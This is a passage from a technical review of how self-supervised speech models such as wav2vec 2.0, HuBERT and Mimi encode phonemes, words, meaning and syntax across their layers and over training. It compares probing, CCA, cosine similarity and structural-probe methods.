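This score is 1 if the token always determines the phoneme and 0 if the two are unrelated. Unlike the score used by Higy and colleagues, it doesn't penalise a codebook for using many tokens per phoneme. Mimi's first codebook scored 0.84 on each of two test sentences, compared with 0.22 and 0.29 after random shuffling. The other seven codebooks scored between 0.56 and 0.67. For comparison, Saloev and colleagues cite a published score of 0.71 for SpeechTokenizer.

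SpeechTokenizer does better than Mimi on ABX but worse on PNMI. This is weak evidence that the two metrics really conflict, because the PNMI scores come from very different data. SpeechTokenizer's score uses the full training set of TIMIT, a collection of read American English with many different sentences, while Mimi's uses only two TIMIT sentences, read by 58 and 55 speakers. Saloev and colleagues call the comparison indicative.

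Their results suggest that using so few sentences raised Mimi's score. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each phoneme's tokens in the two sentences. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 0.693 if they have no token in common. The average over 15 phonemes was 0.61, and /s/ and /g/ reached the maximum. A table that mapped tokens to phonemes using one sentence would therefore fail to identify any /s/ in the other. PNMI doesn't measure this failure because it involves no held-out sentences, but a probe trained on one sentence and tested on the other would have revealed it.

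Saloev and colleagues interpret the variation as evidence that tokens encode context-dependent versions of phonemes. Within a sentence, most tokens belonged mainly to one phoneme, but each phoneme was spread over the equivalent of about six equally common tokens. Their interpretation is plausible because the /s/ sounds in the two sentences have different neighbours. But with only two sentences, it's hard to tell whether the variation comes from neighbouring sounds, the particular words or the position in the sentence.

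They also checked whether the first codebook matters for intelligible speech, using eight other sentences by one speaker. Encoding and decoding the speech with Mimi raised a separate speech recogniser's word error rate from 19% to 49%. Replacing every first-codebook token with the same token raised it further, to 70%. The first codebook evidently contributes something that the recogniser uses, but the test doesn't establish that this is phoneme identity.

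The objection to ABX also has limits. Défossez and colleagues compared segments such as "beg" and "bag", whose neighbouring consonants are the same and so can't by themselves favour the right answer. Long tokens still make the comparison noisier, because token boundaries fall at different points in each recording. Défossez and colleagues also measured distances between the code vectors rather than edit distances between code numbers, which avoids most of the ties that Higy and colleagues found. With an error rate of 8.1%, ABX can still distinguish most contrasts in Mimi. Mimi scores worse than SpeechTokenizer, but this difference is harder to interpret because it could reflect poorer phoneme information or just coarser timing.

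*Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, a companion study by Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026), also found clearer links between the first codebook and speech sounds than the ABX results had suggested. The links extended to sequences of two, three and four sounds. This would happen if tokens covered several sounds, so testing sequences may suit Mimi better than testing single phonemes.

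## Word identity and word meaning in speech models

A probe that identifies words or their meanings may rely only on sound, since a word's phonemes usually determine both. Three lines of research have tried to separate sound from word identity and meaning, and their findings seem to conflict. The first found that sound dominates every layer, the second that some layers match descriptions of word meaning, and the third that a probe can still identify words after researchers subtract the phonemes.

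### Near-homophones and synonyms

In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) tested whether activations are more similar for words that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", or for words with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "puppy". They took synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Two words counted as near-homophones if the length-adjusted edit distance between their phoneme sequences was at most 0.4, which is true of only about one in a thousand random word pairs.

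They calculated the average cosine similarity for each kind of pair in six models: the base and large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the large version of WavLM, and XLS-R, which learned from many languages. Because of anisotropy, even random pairs had high similarities, so Choi and colleagues subtracted the random average:

$$\text{normalised similarity}=\overline{\cos}(\text{pairs of one kind})-\overline{\cos}(\text{random pairs})$$

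For example, subtracting the random-pair average would change average cosines of 0.96 for near-homophones, 0.93 for synonyms and 0.92 for random pairs to 0.04, 0.01 and 0. This makes different kinds of pairs comparable within a layer. Comparing layers is riskier, because a large shared offset also compresses the differences between cosines, and the subtraction doesn't undo that.

The result also depends on whether the researcher cuts the word out of its sentence before or after running the model. Running the whole sentence through HuBERT-Large and keeping only the word's frames made all kinds of pairs look similar, probably because the Transformer mixes information from the rest of the sentence into every frame. Choi and colleagues therefore cut the word out of the recording first and gave the model only that piece. This removes the influence of the sentence, but also the context that would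 show whether "light" means a lamp or the opposite of heavy.

In every layer of all six models, near-homophones had more similar representations than synonyms did. Synonyms were more similar than random pairs, but their similarity rose and fell across layers along with that of near-homophones, so no layer specialised in meaning. The pattern held for single speakers and for English words paired with words from other languages. Even in WavLM, which was trained only on English, synonyms from different languages were more similar than random pairs. Choi and colleagues suggest that the models may have a limited ability to translate. But related words such as "music" and Spanish "música" also sound alike, which could produce the same result.

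The comparison somewhat favours sound, because the threshold for near-homophones is strict while WordNet's synonym groups can be loose. One group, for example, contains "learn", "study", "read" and "take". A typical synonym pair may therefore be less similar in meaning than a typical near-homophone pair is in sound.

Sound may also dominate simply because it occupies larger directions, as the speaker's voice did in the "cat" and "cut" example. Suppose that sound makes up 90% of each activation's squared length, and that meaning makes up the other 10% in separate directions. The similarity of two words is then

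$$\cos=0.9\,c_{\text{sound}}+0.1\,c_{\text{meaning}}$$

where each $c$ is the cosine within one set of directions. Two perfect synonyms with unrelated sounds score 0.1. Two near-homophones with a sound similarity of 0.6 and unrelated meanings score 0.54. A linear probe could nevertheless read the meaning without error. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the distinction, writing that the existence of information is a separate matter from the distances between activations. Their result shows that sound has more influence on distances than meaning does, which leaves open how much meaning a probe could recover.

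### Intent classification and a bag of words

Speech models do well on some tasks that seem to require meaning. One is intent classification, in which a system classifies spoken commands by what the speaker wants, such as switching on a light. Classifiers trained on frozen speech models have reached over 99% accuracy on Fluent Speech Commands, a widely used dataset.

Choi and colleagues tested whether this task requires any knowledge of meaning. They replaced each command with a bag of words, a list of how often each word occurs. With columns for "blue", "sea", "is" and "red", the sentence "blue sea is blue" becomes 2, 1, 1, 0. Each word has its own column, so the input doesn't show that "lamp" and "light" are related. A decision tree trained on these counts was right every time on both the original test set and one with new speakers. Across two datasets, including harder versions with few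 phrases shared between training and test, it nearly always matched or beat classifiers trained on the speech models.

The experiment shows that a high score on these datasets is not evidence that a speech model encodes meaning. But the decision tree was given correct transcripts, while the speech models had to work from audio, so the experiment doesn't show that speech models fail to encode meaning.

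*Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) compared CCA scores with the performance of individual layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on several tasks, including intent classification. The layers that matched word labels best on CCA also tended to do best on the tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. For intent classification, this agreement between methods may reflect word identity alone.

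### CCA with words, grammar and meaning

In a series of studies, Pasad and various co-authors used CCA to compare each layer's activations with descriptions of the spoken words. They used a weighted version, PWCCA, which gives more weight to correlated directions that account for more of the input. The descriptions covered four properties:

- Word identity has one column for each of 500 words, with a 1 in the column for the word spoken.
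- Pronunciation uses vectors trained to place written words close together if they sound alike.
- Grammar records how often a word serves as each part of speech. "Light", for example, has 0.52 for noun and 0.41 for adjective.
- Meaning records how a word's uses divide among 41 broad categories. "Family" has 0.96 for groups and 0.04 for acts.

The first study, *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021), examined wav2vec 2.0 and measured word meaning by comparing the model with GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from text. In a large version trained on 60,000 hours of speech, word identity was about equally strong from layer 12 to layer 18 of 24. The match with GloVe peaked more narrowly, at layers 14 to 16.

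Pasad and colleagues found a similar result without fitting a projection. They averaged all recordings of each word, calculated cosine similarities between words, and correlated these with people's judgements of how similar the words are in meaning. The correlation was highest at layer 15. That layer beat a baseline that compared spellings and another that used only the pronunciation vectors, but not GloVe or a speech model trained to learn word meanings. Cosine similarity can therefore detect some meaning beyond sound. Averaging over many recordings probably helped, because it removes much of the variation in voice and context. Choi and colleagues compared individual recordings instead.

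*Representing Speech Through Autoregressive Prediction of Cochlear Tokens* (2025) used a similar comparison with human judgements, for pairs such as "water" and "river". According to the paper, earlier work had called speech models' results on this test "modest". The paper reports state-of-the-art scores for its own model, AuriStream.

*What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (Pasad, Chien and colleagues, 2023) extended the CCA analysis to ten models. In all of them, correlation with pronunciation peaked in lower layers than correlation with grammar and meaning. The location of the peaks depended on the training target. They were in the middle layers of wav2vec 2.0, whose targets come from the bottom of its own network, and in higher layers of HuBERT and WavLM, whose targets come from an intermediate layer.

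Huo and Dunbar point out a weakness in the CCA scores for grammar and meaning. Every word has one fixed vector, so activations that identify the word can also predict its vector to some extent, even if they contain no meaning. Suppose 768 activation values distinguish 4,000 equally common words arbitrarily. A linear regression on the words' average activations would still explain about 768/4,000, or 19%, of the variance in unrelated word vectors, a correlation of about 0.44. The correlation would persist on new recordings of the same words, so only a test on new words would expose the problem. The narrower peak for meaning is some evidence against this explanation, since a score that reflected only word identity should vary across layers in the same way as the score for word identity.

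### Which methods gave the same layer profile

Pasad and colleagues also found a clear conflict between CCA and cosine similarity. The models had similar CCA scores for word identity, but differed widely in how well they could tell whether two recordings contained the same word. This test averaged each word's frames and compared the averages by cosine similarity. Wav2vec 2.0 did much worse on it than WavLM.

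They then compared the recordings in other ways. Dynamic time warping, which aligns two recordings and compares them frame by frame, improved the score of every model they tried and narrowed the gap. A small recurrent network trained on the frames narrowed it further. With that network, the base version of wav2vec 2.0 reached an average precision of 0.93, against 0.95 for WavLM, where 1 means that every same-word pair ranks above every different-word pair. Wav2vec 2.0 encoded which word was spoken, but averaging the frames and comparing the averages by cosine similarity missed much of that information.

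The position of the frames matters too. For wav2vec 2.0, using the second quarter of a word gave a better cosine result than using the whole word. On CCA, the middle quarters and the whole word scored about the same.

In her thesis, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), Pasad compared more methods on the same labels. She used the base and large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec, which learns to predict a combination of activations from its own upper layers. The table gives three cases she examined closely. The mutual information scores are based on clusters of activations.

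| Property and model | Similar layer profiles | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Word identity in wav2vec 2.0 (base) | CCA, CKA, Procrustes, mutual information and a linear probe | Slight, mainly for CKA and the probe |
| Meaning categories in HuBERT (large) | CCA and CKA | Procrustes is close to zero in every layer |
| Phonemes in data2vec (base) | CCA and the probe form one group; CKA, Procrustes and mutual information form another | The second group peaks at layer 4 and then falls, while CCA has a second peak and the probe stays high |

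The methods disagree about data2vec in the way we would expect mathematically if a label were encoded in directions that account for little of the variance. Mutual information agrees with CKA and Procrustes because its clustering step groups activations by distance. The upper layers of data2vec may therefore encode phonemes in these low-variance directions, although Pasad did not test this.

CKA scores were low, never above 0.4 for phonemes and words or 0.2 for meaning. Pasad suggests that CKA is less sensitive than the other methods. CKA's formula also gives low scores when a layer encodes many things besides the label.

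Pasad then compared the scores with each layer's performance on speech recognition, phoneme recognition and two tasks that involve understanding commands. CCA and the probe tracked performance better than CKA and mutual information did. When she compared different models, many layers had equally high probe accuracy but performed differently on the tasks, so she recommends PWCCA. She cautions that she tried only four tasks, with one kind of classifier for each.

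### Subtracting the phonemes

Huo and Dunbar object that cosine similarity can miss information because irrelevant directions obscure it, and they apply this objection to the study by Choi and colleagues. They used a different method to ask a related question, whether a linear probe can still identify words after the phoneme information is removed.

They removed it by residualisation, which means subtracting from each activation the part that a regression can predict from a label. They took the base versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, and labelled every frame of a set of English audiobook recordings with its phoneme and its word. The recordings contained 8,217 different words. After standardising each dimension, they fitted a ridge regression that predicted a frame's activation from its phoneme. With one label per frame and centred activations, the prediction for phoneme $k$ is nearly an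 average:

$$\hat h_k=\frac{1}{n_k+\alpha}\sum_{t:\,y_t=k}h_t,\qquad r_t=h_t-\hat h_{y_t}$$

Here $y_t$ is the phoneme at frame $t$, $n_k$ is the number of frames with phoneme $k$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty, set between 0.0001 and 1. A frame from the vowel of "cat" loses whatever it has in common with the average /æ/. The remainder $r_t$ contains whatever distinguishes the frame from other /æ/ frames, including the speaker's voice, the neighbouring sounds and possibly the word.

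Huo and Dunbar repeated the procedure with diphones, which are sequences of two phonemes (/kæ/ or /æt/), and with triphones (/kæt/). Some of these sequences are also whole short words, as /kæt/ is "cat", so subtracting their averages could remove the word along with the sounds. To avoid this, they estimated each average only from frames in which the sequence was part of a longer word, such as "cattle" or "category".

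To check the removal, they trained a second probe to recognise phonemes. The table gives its accuracy.

| Model and activations | Last convolutional layer | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, original | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| HuBERT, phonemes subtracted | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| wav2vec 2.0, original | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
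| wav2vec 2.0, phonemes subtracted | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

In the middle layers, accuracy fell to about 0.27, still above the baseline of 0.116, so the removal was substantial but incomplete.

In HuBERT's last convolutional layer, subtraction made phonemes easier to recognise. This can happen because the procedure uses each frame's correct label to decide what to subtract. If the estimated average for /æ/ is slightly off, every /æ/ frame receives the same small error, which a probe can learn to detect. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy fell below 0.16 in layers 1 to 10 of both models when Huo and Dunbar also used one-phoneme words such as "a" and "I" to estimate the averages.

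### Words without their local sounds

With the original activations, the word probe did poorly in the last convolutional layer and reached somewhat over 90% accuracy in the best Transformer layers (9 and 10 in HuBERT, 7 and 8 in wav2vec 2.0). Subtracting phonemes did not change this pattern. Subtracting diphones lowered accuracy slightly more, mainly in earlier layers.

Subtracting triphones lowered accuracy substantially in most layers. In the best layers, words of three to six phonemes became much harder to identify, but accuracy stayed well above two baselines. The first always predicts the most common word of the right length, which is correct for 14.9% of three-phoneme words and 0.4% of four-phoneme words. The second, stricter baseline predicts the most common word containing the given triphone and is correct 50.3% of the time. Because accuracy exceeded this second baseline, leftover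 triphone information can't fully explain the result.

Sounds further away might explain more of it. Huo and Dunbar stopped at three phonemes because longer sequences are too rare for reliable averages, and they say that the models may simply combine sounds over a longer stretch. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They took the middle frame of each phoneme and calculated how the average activation changes with a property of a nearby phoneme. For voicing, the vibration that distinguishes /b/ from /p/, the vector for the preceding phoneme is

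$$v^{-1}=\mathbb{E}[h\mid\text{previous phoneme voiced}]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid\text{previous phoneme unvoiced}]$$

The vectors for the previous, current and next phonemes were nearly at right angles, so a single frame can encode all three separately. There were also weaker vectors for phonemes two positions away, so a frame from the /æ/ in "planet" could still contain traces of the initial /p/ and the second vowel after researchers subtract /læn/. Those traces, together with any leftover triphone information, might be enough to identify the word.

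Choi and colleagues also found that methods disagreed. They tested analogies, such as whether adding the difference between [d] and [t] to [p] gives something close to [b]. For phonemes two positions away, almost no analogies succeeded, although the averaged vectors had a clear structure. They suggest that each frame mixes many components, which makes the analogy test too noisy to detect weak components.

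The word probe's accuracy also depends on how Huo and Dunbar divided their data. They used five-fold cross-validation but don't specify whether they kept all frames of a recording in the same fold. If they didn't, the probe could have been trained on some frames of a word and tested on others from the same utterance. The poor result in the convolutional layer suggests that a shared voice alone isn't enough for high accuracy, but Transformer layers also add information about the sentence to each frame, which could help the probe.

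The models could encode words independently of local sound without encoding what the words mean. A layer that assigned every word an arbitrary code would do perfectly on Huo and Dunbar's test, although "dog" would be no closer to "puppy" than to "dig". Huo and Dunbar say their results don't show whether the models encode meaning or grammar.

Their study therefore limits the conclusion of Choi and colleagues but doesn't refute it. Even when sound dominates the distances between words, a probe can find word information that local sounds don't explain, but synonyms may still be far apart. A more direct test would repeat the comparison of synonyms and near-homophones after residualisation. In the example with 90% sound and 10% meaning, removing the sound would make synonyms closer together than near-homophones.

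### Word discovery

Huo and Dunbar tested residualisation on one task that depends on distances: word discovery, in which an algorithm has to find the words in continuous speech without a transcript. Their algorithm used layer 9 of HuBERT. It placed boundaries where neighbouring frames differed sharply, then grouped the resulting segments into 13,967 clusters. They scored the clusters by the average edit distance between the phoneme sequences of their members, so a cluster containing only recordings of "cat" would score 0.

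| Information subtracted | Edit distance within clusters (lower is better) | F1 score for finding whole words (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.162 |
| Phonemes | 0.463 | 0.169 |
| Left diphones | 0.490 | 0.162 |
| Right diphones | 0.474 | 0.160 |
| Triphones | 0.556 | 0.136 |

Subtracting phonemes improved both scores, as it did with two other settings of the boundary detector. But in the setting where the original activations clustered best, the edit distance improved only from 0.443 to 0.439.

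The same subtraction had not improved the word probe's results. This contrast is expected if phoneme differences obscure word information in distances, because a probe can already ignore those differences. The evidence is modest, since the gains are small and the subtraction relies on correct phoneme labels, which a real word-discovery system wouldn't have. Subtracting triphones made the results worse because, according to Huo and Dunbar, phoneme sequences help reveal where words begin and end.

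### Sentence meaning

Whole sentences allow a more direct test of meaning. Pasad and colleagues took 638 pairs of spoken sentences that people had rated for similarity in meaning, averaged the activations over each sentence, and compared the averages by cosine similarity. The proportion of words that two sentences share correlates at 0.4 with the human ratings. The best layers of the speech models exceeded this by at least half, and the highest score was 0.64, from a model that had also learned from images. A text model reached 0.77. Distances between averaged activations therefore reflect some meaning that shared words alone don't account for.

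Comparing speech with its translation separates meaning from sound more sharply. In *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026), Krahn and Fosler-Lussier trained linear maps from speech activations to the vectors that a text model assigns to English translations. For each spoken sentence, they then picked the closest of 350 English sentences. With the best self-supervised model, w2v-BERT 2.0, this was the correct translation 36% of the time, averaged across 39 languages other than English. With an untrained copy of WavLM, it was correct 0.38% of the time in a test on eight languages, which is close to chance.

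Such a map can still learn to associate the sounds of one language with English meanings. A trained WavLM reached 13%, although its training data contained only English speech and it could hardly encode the meanings of words in the other languages. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier therefore also trained maps on all languages except the one in the test. With the largest model, OmniASR-7B, this gave 33%, slightly more than the 30% from maps trained on the test language. The maps trained without the test language could not have learned its words, though they had more training data overall.

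Names such as "London" sound alike in many languages, which could raise the scores. When Krahn and Fosler-Lussier replaced names in the English sentences with phrases such as "the place", the two strongest models still scored 33% and 31% on languages the map was not trained on, compared with 6% for WavLM. Other words that sound alike across languages could account for some of these remaining scores.

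As with single words, pooling mattered, and replacing the plain average with a learned weighted average raised w2v-BERT 2.0's score from 36% to 52%. The choice of recordings also mattered. On Bible readings with one speaker per language, even WavLM averaged 48%, but maps trained on other languages did far worse than maps trained on the test language. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier conclude that regularities in one speaker's voice and recording conditions can make a model seem to encode more meaning than it does.

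## Syntax and the order of learning in speech models

Syntax is a harder test for a speech model than phonemes or words, because grammatical relations have no fixed sound and can link words that are seconds apart. In *Wave to Syntax*, Shen, Alishahi and colleagues (2023) used two methods to look for syntax in the same models. For about 24,600 audiobook utterances and 27,500 spoken picture captions, they averaged each layer's activations over the utterance and generated a syntax tree with an automatic parser.

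### Tree depth and tree similarity

One method, a ridge regression, predicted the depth of an utterance's tree. "The cat slept" has a shallow tree, while "The cat that chased the dog slept" has a deeper one because it has a clause inside a clause. The other method, RSA-regress, predicted how similar an utterance's tree is to the trees of 200 anchor sentences. Shen and colleagues first removed the words from the trees so that only their shape counted.

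With both methods, syntax appeared mainly in the middle layers of the speech models, and BERT had higher and steadier scores across its layers. BERT was clearly ahead on tree depth, but the best speech layers came close to it on tree similarity. The closest belonged to a large wav2vec 2.0 model.

That result is weaker than it looks because the large model had been trained further on transcripts, so it had learned partly from text. RSA-regress also distinguishes poorly between good and bad models. In Chrupała and Alishahi's test on English sentences, an untrained copy of BERT scored nearly as high as the trained model. Shen and colleagues didn't test an untrained speech model, so their results don't show how much of the speech models' tree-similarity score came from training.

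They did include two other controls. The first is a regression on the number of words. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, so this measures how well a layer that encoded only length would predict tree depth, which is fairly well. The second, stricter control is a bag of words, which counts the words in a sentence but ignores their order. The counts add up to the sentence length, and they are also strong evidence of structure. "Because" and "who" usually introduce a clause, and "the" nearly always begins a noun phrase. A model that recognised words but encoded nothing about how they combine could therefore predict much of a tree's shape.

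The middle speech layers predicted tree depth better than the bag of words did once the regression also received the word count. Averaging over time probably removes some information about length, which would explain why adding it back helped. Shen and colleagues concluded that most of the syntax in speech models is "entangled with lexical representations" and not abstract. The controls support this caution but can't settle the question, because a layer that scores the same as a bag of words may still encode something different from the words. A better test would measure how much the activations improve a prediction that already uses the bag of words, though even an improvement could come from word order alone.

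Singla and colleagues (2022) reported that speech models encode most linguistic features more strongly than BERT does. Shen and colleagues find this implausible and suspect that the scores came from the probes' own training data.

### The structural probe

Depth and tree similarity describe whole sentences. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether a model's activations also encode which words belong together. They used dependency trees, in which every word except the root attaches to one other word, its head. The distance between two words is the number of links between them in the tree.

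*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (Hewitt, 2019) uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" to show that neighboring words can be far apart in a syntax tree. "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree, while "chef" is only one link away because the chef was the one out of food.

The structural probe looks for a matrix $B$ that makes distances between activations match distances in the tree. For words $i$ and $j$ the predicted distance is

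$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

and training minimises the average gap between this number and the number of links. The method is a hybrid of the two families. Supervised training chooses the directions, as in a probe, and the score then depends on distances within them, as in a similarity analysis.

The researcher turns the predictions into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The attachment score is the percentage of links that match the correct tree, ignoring their direction. The chef sentence has 11 words and so 10 links. Joining each word to the next would get 7 of them right, missing the links from "chef" to "was", from "chef" to "ran" and from "to" to "store".

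A chain of neighbours is therefore an important baseline. Hewitt and Manning also tested an untrained recurrent layer on top of word vectors that contain no context. On English newspaper text they found:

| | Attachment score | Correlation with tree distances |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbouring words | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| Word vectors with an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| BERT (large), layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

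Models can score fairly well in the correlation column without any training on speech. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) applied the structural probe to synthesised English sentences. The base wav2vec 2.0 model reached a correlation of 0.76, close to the 0.81 for Pythia and 0.82 for Llama 2, two text models with many more parameters. Models trained only on music or environmental sounds also did fairly well, which Orhan and colleagues explained by comparing each model's predicted distances with those in the real tree and in a chain of neighbours. The non-speech models' distances matched the chain about as well as the real tree, whereas those of the models trained on English matched the real tree better than the chain.

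De Heer Kloots and colleagues made the same check with the attachment score in their 2026 study of Dutch. All of their speech-trained models eventually matched the correct trees better than the chains, while the model trained on non-speech sounds matched the chains better. Two studies of different languages thus found structure that word order alone doesn't explain. Neither check rules out that word identity contributed to the results, which was Shen and colleagues' main concern.

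Ordinary linear probes show a similar pattern across layers. *What has LeBenchmark Learnt about French Syntax?* (Dugonjić, Pupier and colleagues, 2024) examined a 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 7,000 hours of French, probing it on recordings of mostly spontaneous conversation. One probe classified each word's part of speech into one of 20 categories, and another predicted the position of the word's head relative to the word, such as three words later. Accuracy peaked at 65.5% in layer 15 for parts of speech and at 52% in layer 14 for heads. An untrained copy of the model averaged 24% for parts of speech and 35% for heads. In the trained model's last layers, accuracy on heads fell to the untrained level.

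The head probe did best on the root and on words next to their heads, so much of its success came from local links. The part-of-speech probe could have memorized that particular words are nouns, because Dugonjić and colleagues split their data at random and many words must have appeared in both training and test. De Heer Kloots and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on words absent from training.

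### Why HuBERT's last layers differ

Probes, tree similarity and structural probes all show that self-supervised speech models encode syntax most strongly in their middle layers, with a drop near the last layer. The drop seems to depend on what the model is trained to predict. Shen and colleagues found that it shrank after training on transcription. The drop was absent from a model whose later training consisted only of matching speech to pictures, but present in a version that also kept the self-supervised task.

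CCA scores for phonemes and words fall sharply in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 but not in those of HuBERT. This difference may come from the models' training objectives or from HuBERT's use of iterative refinement. In the first iteration, HuBERT learns to predict clusters of simple acoustic features. A new model then starts from random weights and learns to predict clusters of the first model's activations.

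Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, separated the two. The objectives are closer than their names suggest, since both have the form

$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x,e_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x,e_{c'})/\tau)}$$

Here $x$ is the model's output for a hidden frame, $e_c$ is the vector for the correct label, sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. In HuBERT, $C$ contains every label. In wav2vec 2.0, it contains the correct label and a sample of wrong ones from other hidden frames of the same utterance.

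Huo and Dunbar trained two versions of HuBERT for two iterations each, one with the standard objective and one with the wav2vec 2.0 objective. Both second-iteration models predicted the same targets, 500 clusters from layer 6 of the standard first-iteration model. The two models in each iteration therefore differed only in their objective.

The objective made little difference to the CCA scores. The iteration made a large one:

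| CCA score with | First iteration | Second iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Peaks at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7, then falls almost to its starting level | Peaks at about 0.66 in layer 9, then falls much less |
| Phonemes | Falls steeply after layer 9 | No steep fall |
| Speakers | Highest in the last layers | Drops in the last layers |

Longer training didn't explain the result. Huo and Dunbar trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for 500,000 updates, as many as two HuBERT iterations combined, and its profile resembled that of the first HuBERT iteration. A third HuBERT iteration raised the word scores further and lowered the speaker scores again. Huo and Dunbar's explanation is that the last layers convert the model's internal categories into whatever the targets require, so word and phoneme information fades there if the targets are acoustic but stays if they already reflect phonemes and words.

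De Heer Kloots and colleagues reached a matching conclusion without CCA. They trained two copies each of wav2vec 2.0, first-iteration HuBERT and second-iteration HuBERT on the same Dutch recordings, and measured them with clustering scores, RSA, ABX and the structural probe. Acoustic, phonetic and syllable information peaked one after another in the earlier layers of wav2vec 2.0 and first-iteration HuBERT, and most word-level and syntactic information peaked in layer 7. Second-iteration HuBERT still encoded phones, syllables and word forms in its final layers.

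Their study also tested something Huo and Dunbar didn't, and found that scores for word meaning, parts of speech and syntax still dropped in the last layer of second-iteration HuBERT. This fits the explanation based on targets, because the targets came from layer 6 of the first-iteration model, where parts of speech and syntax scored no better than in a model that had never been trained on speech. Yet the second-iteration model's best scores for both were higher than the first's, so the second round of training evidently helped it learn syntax that was barely measurable in its targets.

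### What trained probes add

Tanibata and colleagues used small neural-network probes to track HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 through training. Phonemes were easiest to decode from layer 5 at the end of HuBERT's first iteration, after 250,000 updates, and from layer 9 after 250,000 updates of the second iteration. A linear probe gave the same two layers, so the shift doesn't depend on the probe's hidden layer.

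This supports the claim that changing the targets changes the layer profile, because the objective and the number of updates stayed the same. It can't show that the objective is unimportant, because that requires changing the objective while holding the targets fixed. Only Huo and Dunbar did so. In the Dutch study, wav2vec 2.0 and first-iteration HuBERT differ in both targets and objective.

The evidence for the shift itself has a gap. The comparison with equal training relies on which layer scored best. Tanibata and colleagues trained each model once, and layer 5 led by less than 0.002 on the F1 score, so its lead could be chance. The change in average scores is more robust, with layers 10 to 12 rising from 0.61 to 0.74 while layers 1 to 3 barely changed (0.67 and 0.68). But those averages come from unequal training, with 250,000 updates in the first iteration and 400,000 in the second.

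In their wav2vec 2.0 model, the phoneme score settled at a peak in layers 7 and 8 after about 20,000 updates, higher in the network than the peak of first-iteration HuBERT. The peak score ended at 0.83, against 0.76 for HuBERT after both iterations. A second iteration like HuBERT's is therefore not necessary for an accurate phoneme probe or for a peak above layer 5. The wav2vec 2.0 score fell in the last two layers, as expected, to 0.72 and 0.69. The difference in peak scores between the two models is hard to interpret because wav2vec 2.0 also processed almost four times as much audio per update.

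### The order of learning

Shen and colleagues analysed finished models, as did Huo and Dunbar. The three 2026 studies also analysed checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

| Study | Methods | Order |
|---|---|---|
| De Heer Kloots and colleagues | Different methods for different properties | Acoustics, then phones, syllables and words, then parts of speech and syntax |
| Orhan and colleagues | Structural probe throughout | Phonemes, then some word meaning, then syntax |
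| Tanibata and colleagues | Trained probes | Absolute pitch and phoneme boundaries early, phoneme identity gradually |

In the Dutch wav2vec 2.0 model that de Heer Kloots and colleagues describe in most detail, the acoustic score rose sharply in the first 10,000 updates and then levelled off. Most linguistic scores overtook those of the non-speech model at around 10,000 updates, but parts of speech took until about 25,000 and dependency structure until about 50,000. First-iteration HuBERT learned in a similar order. In second-iteration HuBERT, the properties developed more in parallel, and phones and syllables, the properties best encoded in its targets, reached their maximum first. Both copies of each model showed much the same pattern, so the order isn't due to the random starting weights.

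Tanibata and colleagues found that models learn phoneme identity late, whereas the other two studies found that they learn it before words and syntax. The findings are compatible because Tanibata and colleagues tested nothing above the phoneme except lexical stress. They wanted to see whether models learn prosody, such as pitch and stress, before speech sounds. They found that models learn phoneme boundaries early, and both phoneme identity and stress later. After only 100 updates, a probe could locate phoneme boundaries with an F1 score of 0.65 to 0.68, compared with final scores of 0.76 and 0.79. The phoneme identity score started at 0.18. Stress took tens of thousands of updates to approach its final level in wav2vec 2.0 and longer in HuBERT.

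Tanibata and colleagues conclude that models first encode whatever is closest to the sound. But the boundary result suggests that some properties are easy to decode early without having been learned early. After 100 updates, a model has learned almost nothing, so most of the boundary score probably comes from the sound itself and the design of the network. Tanibata and colleagues acknowledge that they had no model of the same design trained on other sounds to separate what was learned from what was easy to decode.

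Within the sequence, the evidence is weakest for word meaning. Orhan and colleagues tested whether distances between nouns matched the number of steps between them in WordNet. On English nouns, a large wav2vec 2.0 model trained on English scored 0.147, but one of the same size trained on French scored 0.126. Similarity in sound can produce such scores, because some nouns that are close in WordNet, such as "dog" and "hunting dog", share a word. The English models did group nouns into semantic categories better than the controls did, so some of the effect may reflect meaning. Still, Orhan and colleagues leave open whether speech models learn word meaning before syntax.

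### Separating the property from the method

De Heer Kloots and colleagues deliberately avoided ordinary classification probes. They cite a 2019 study of text models by Saphra and Lopez as evidence that other measures follow changes during training more closely. They then chose a method to suit each property:

| Method | Properties |
|---|---|
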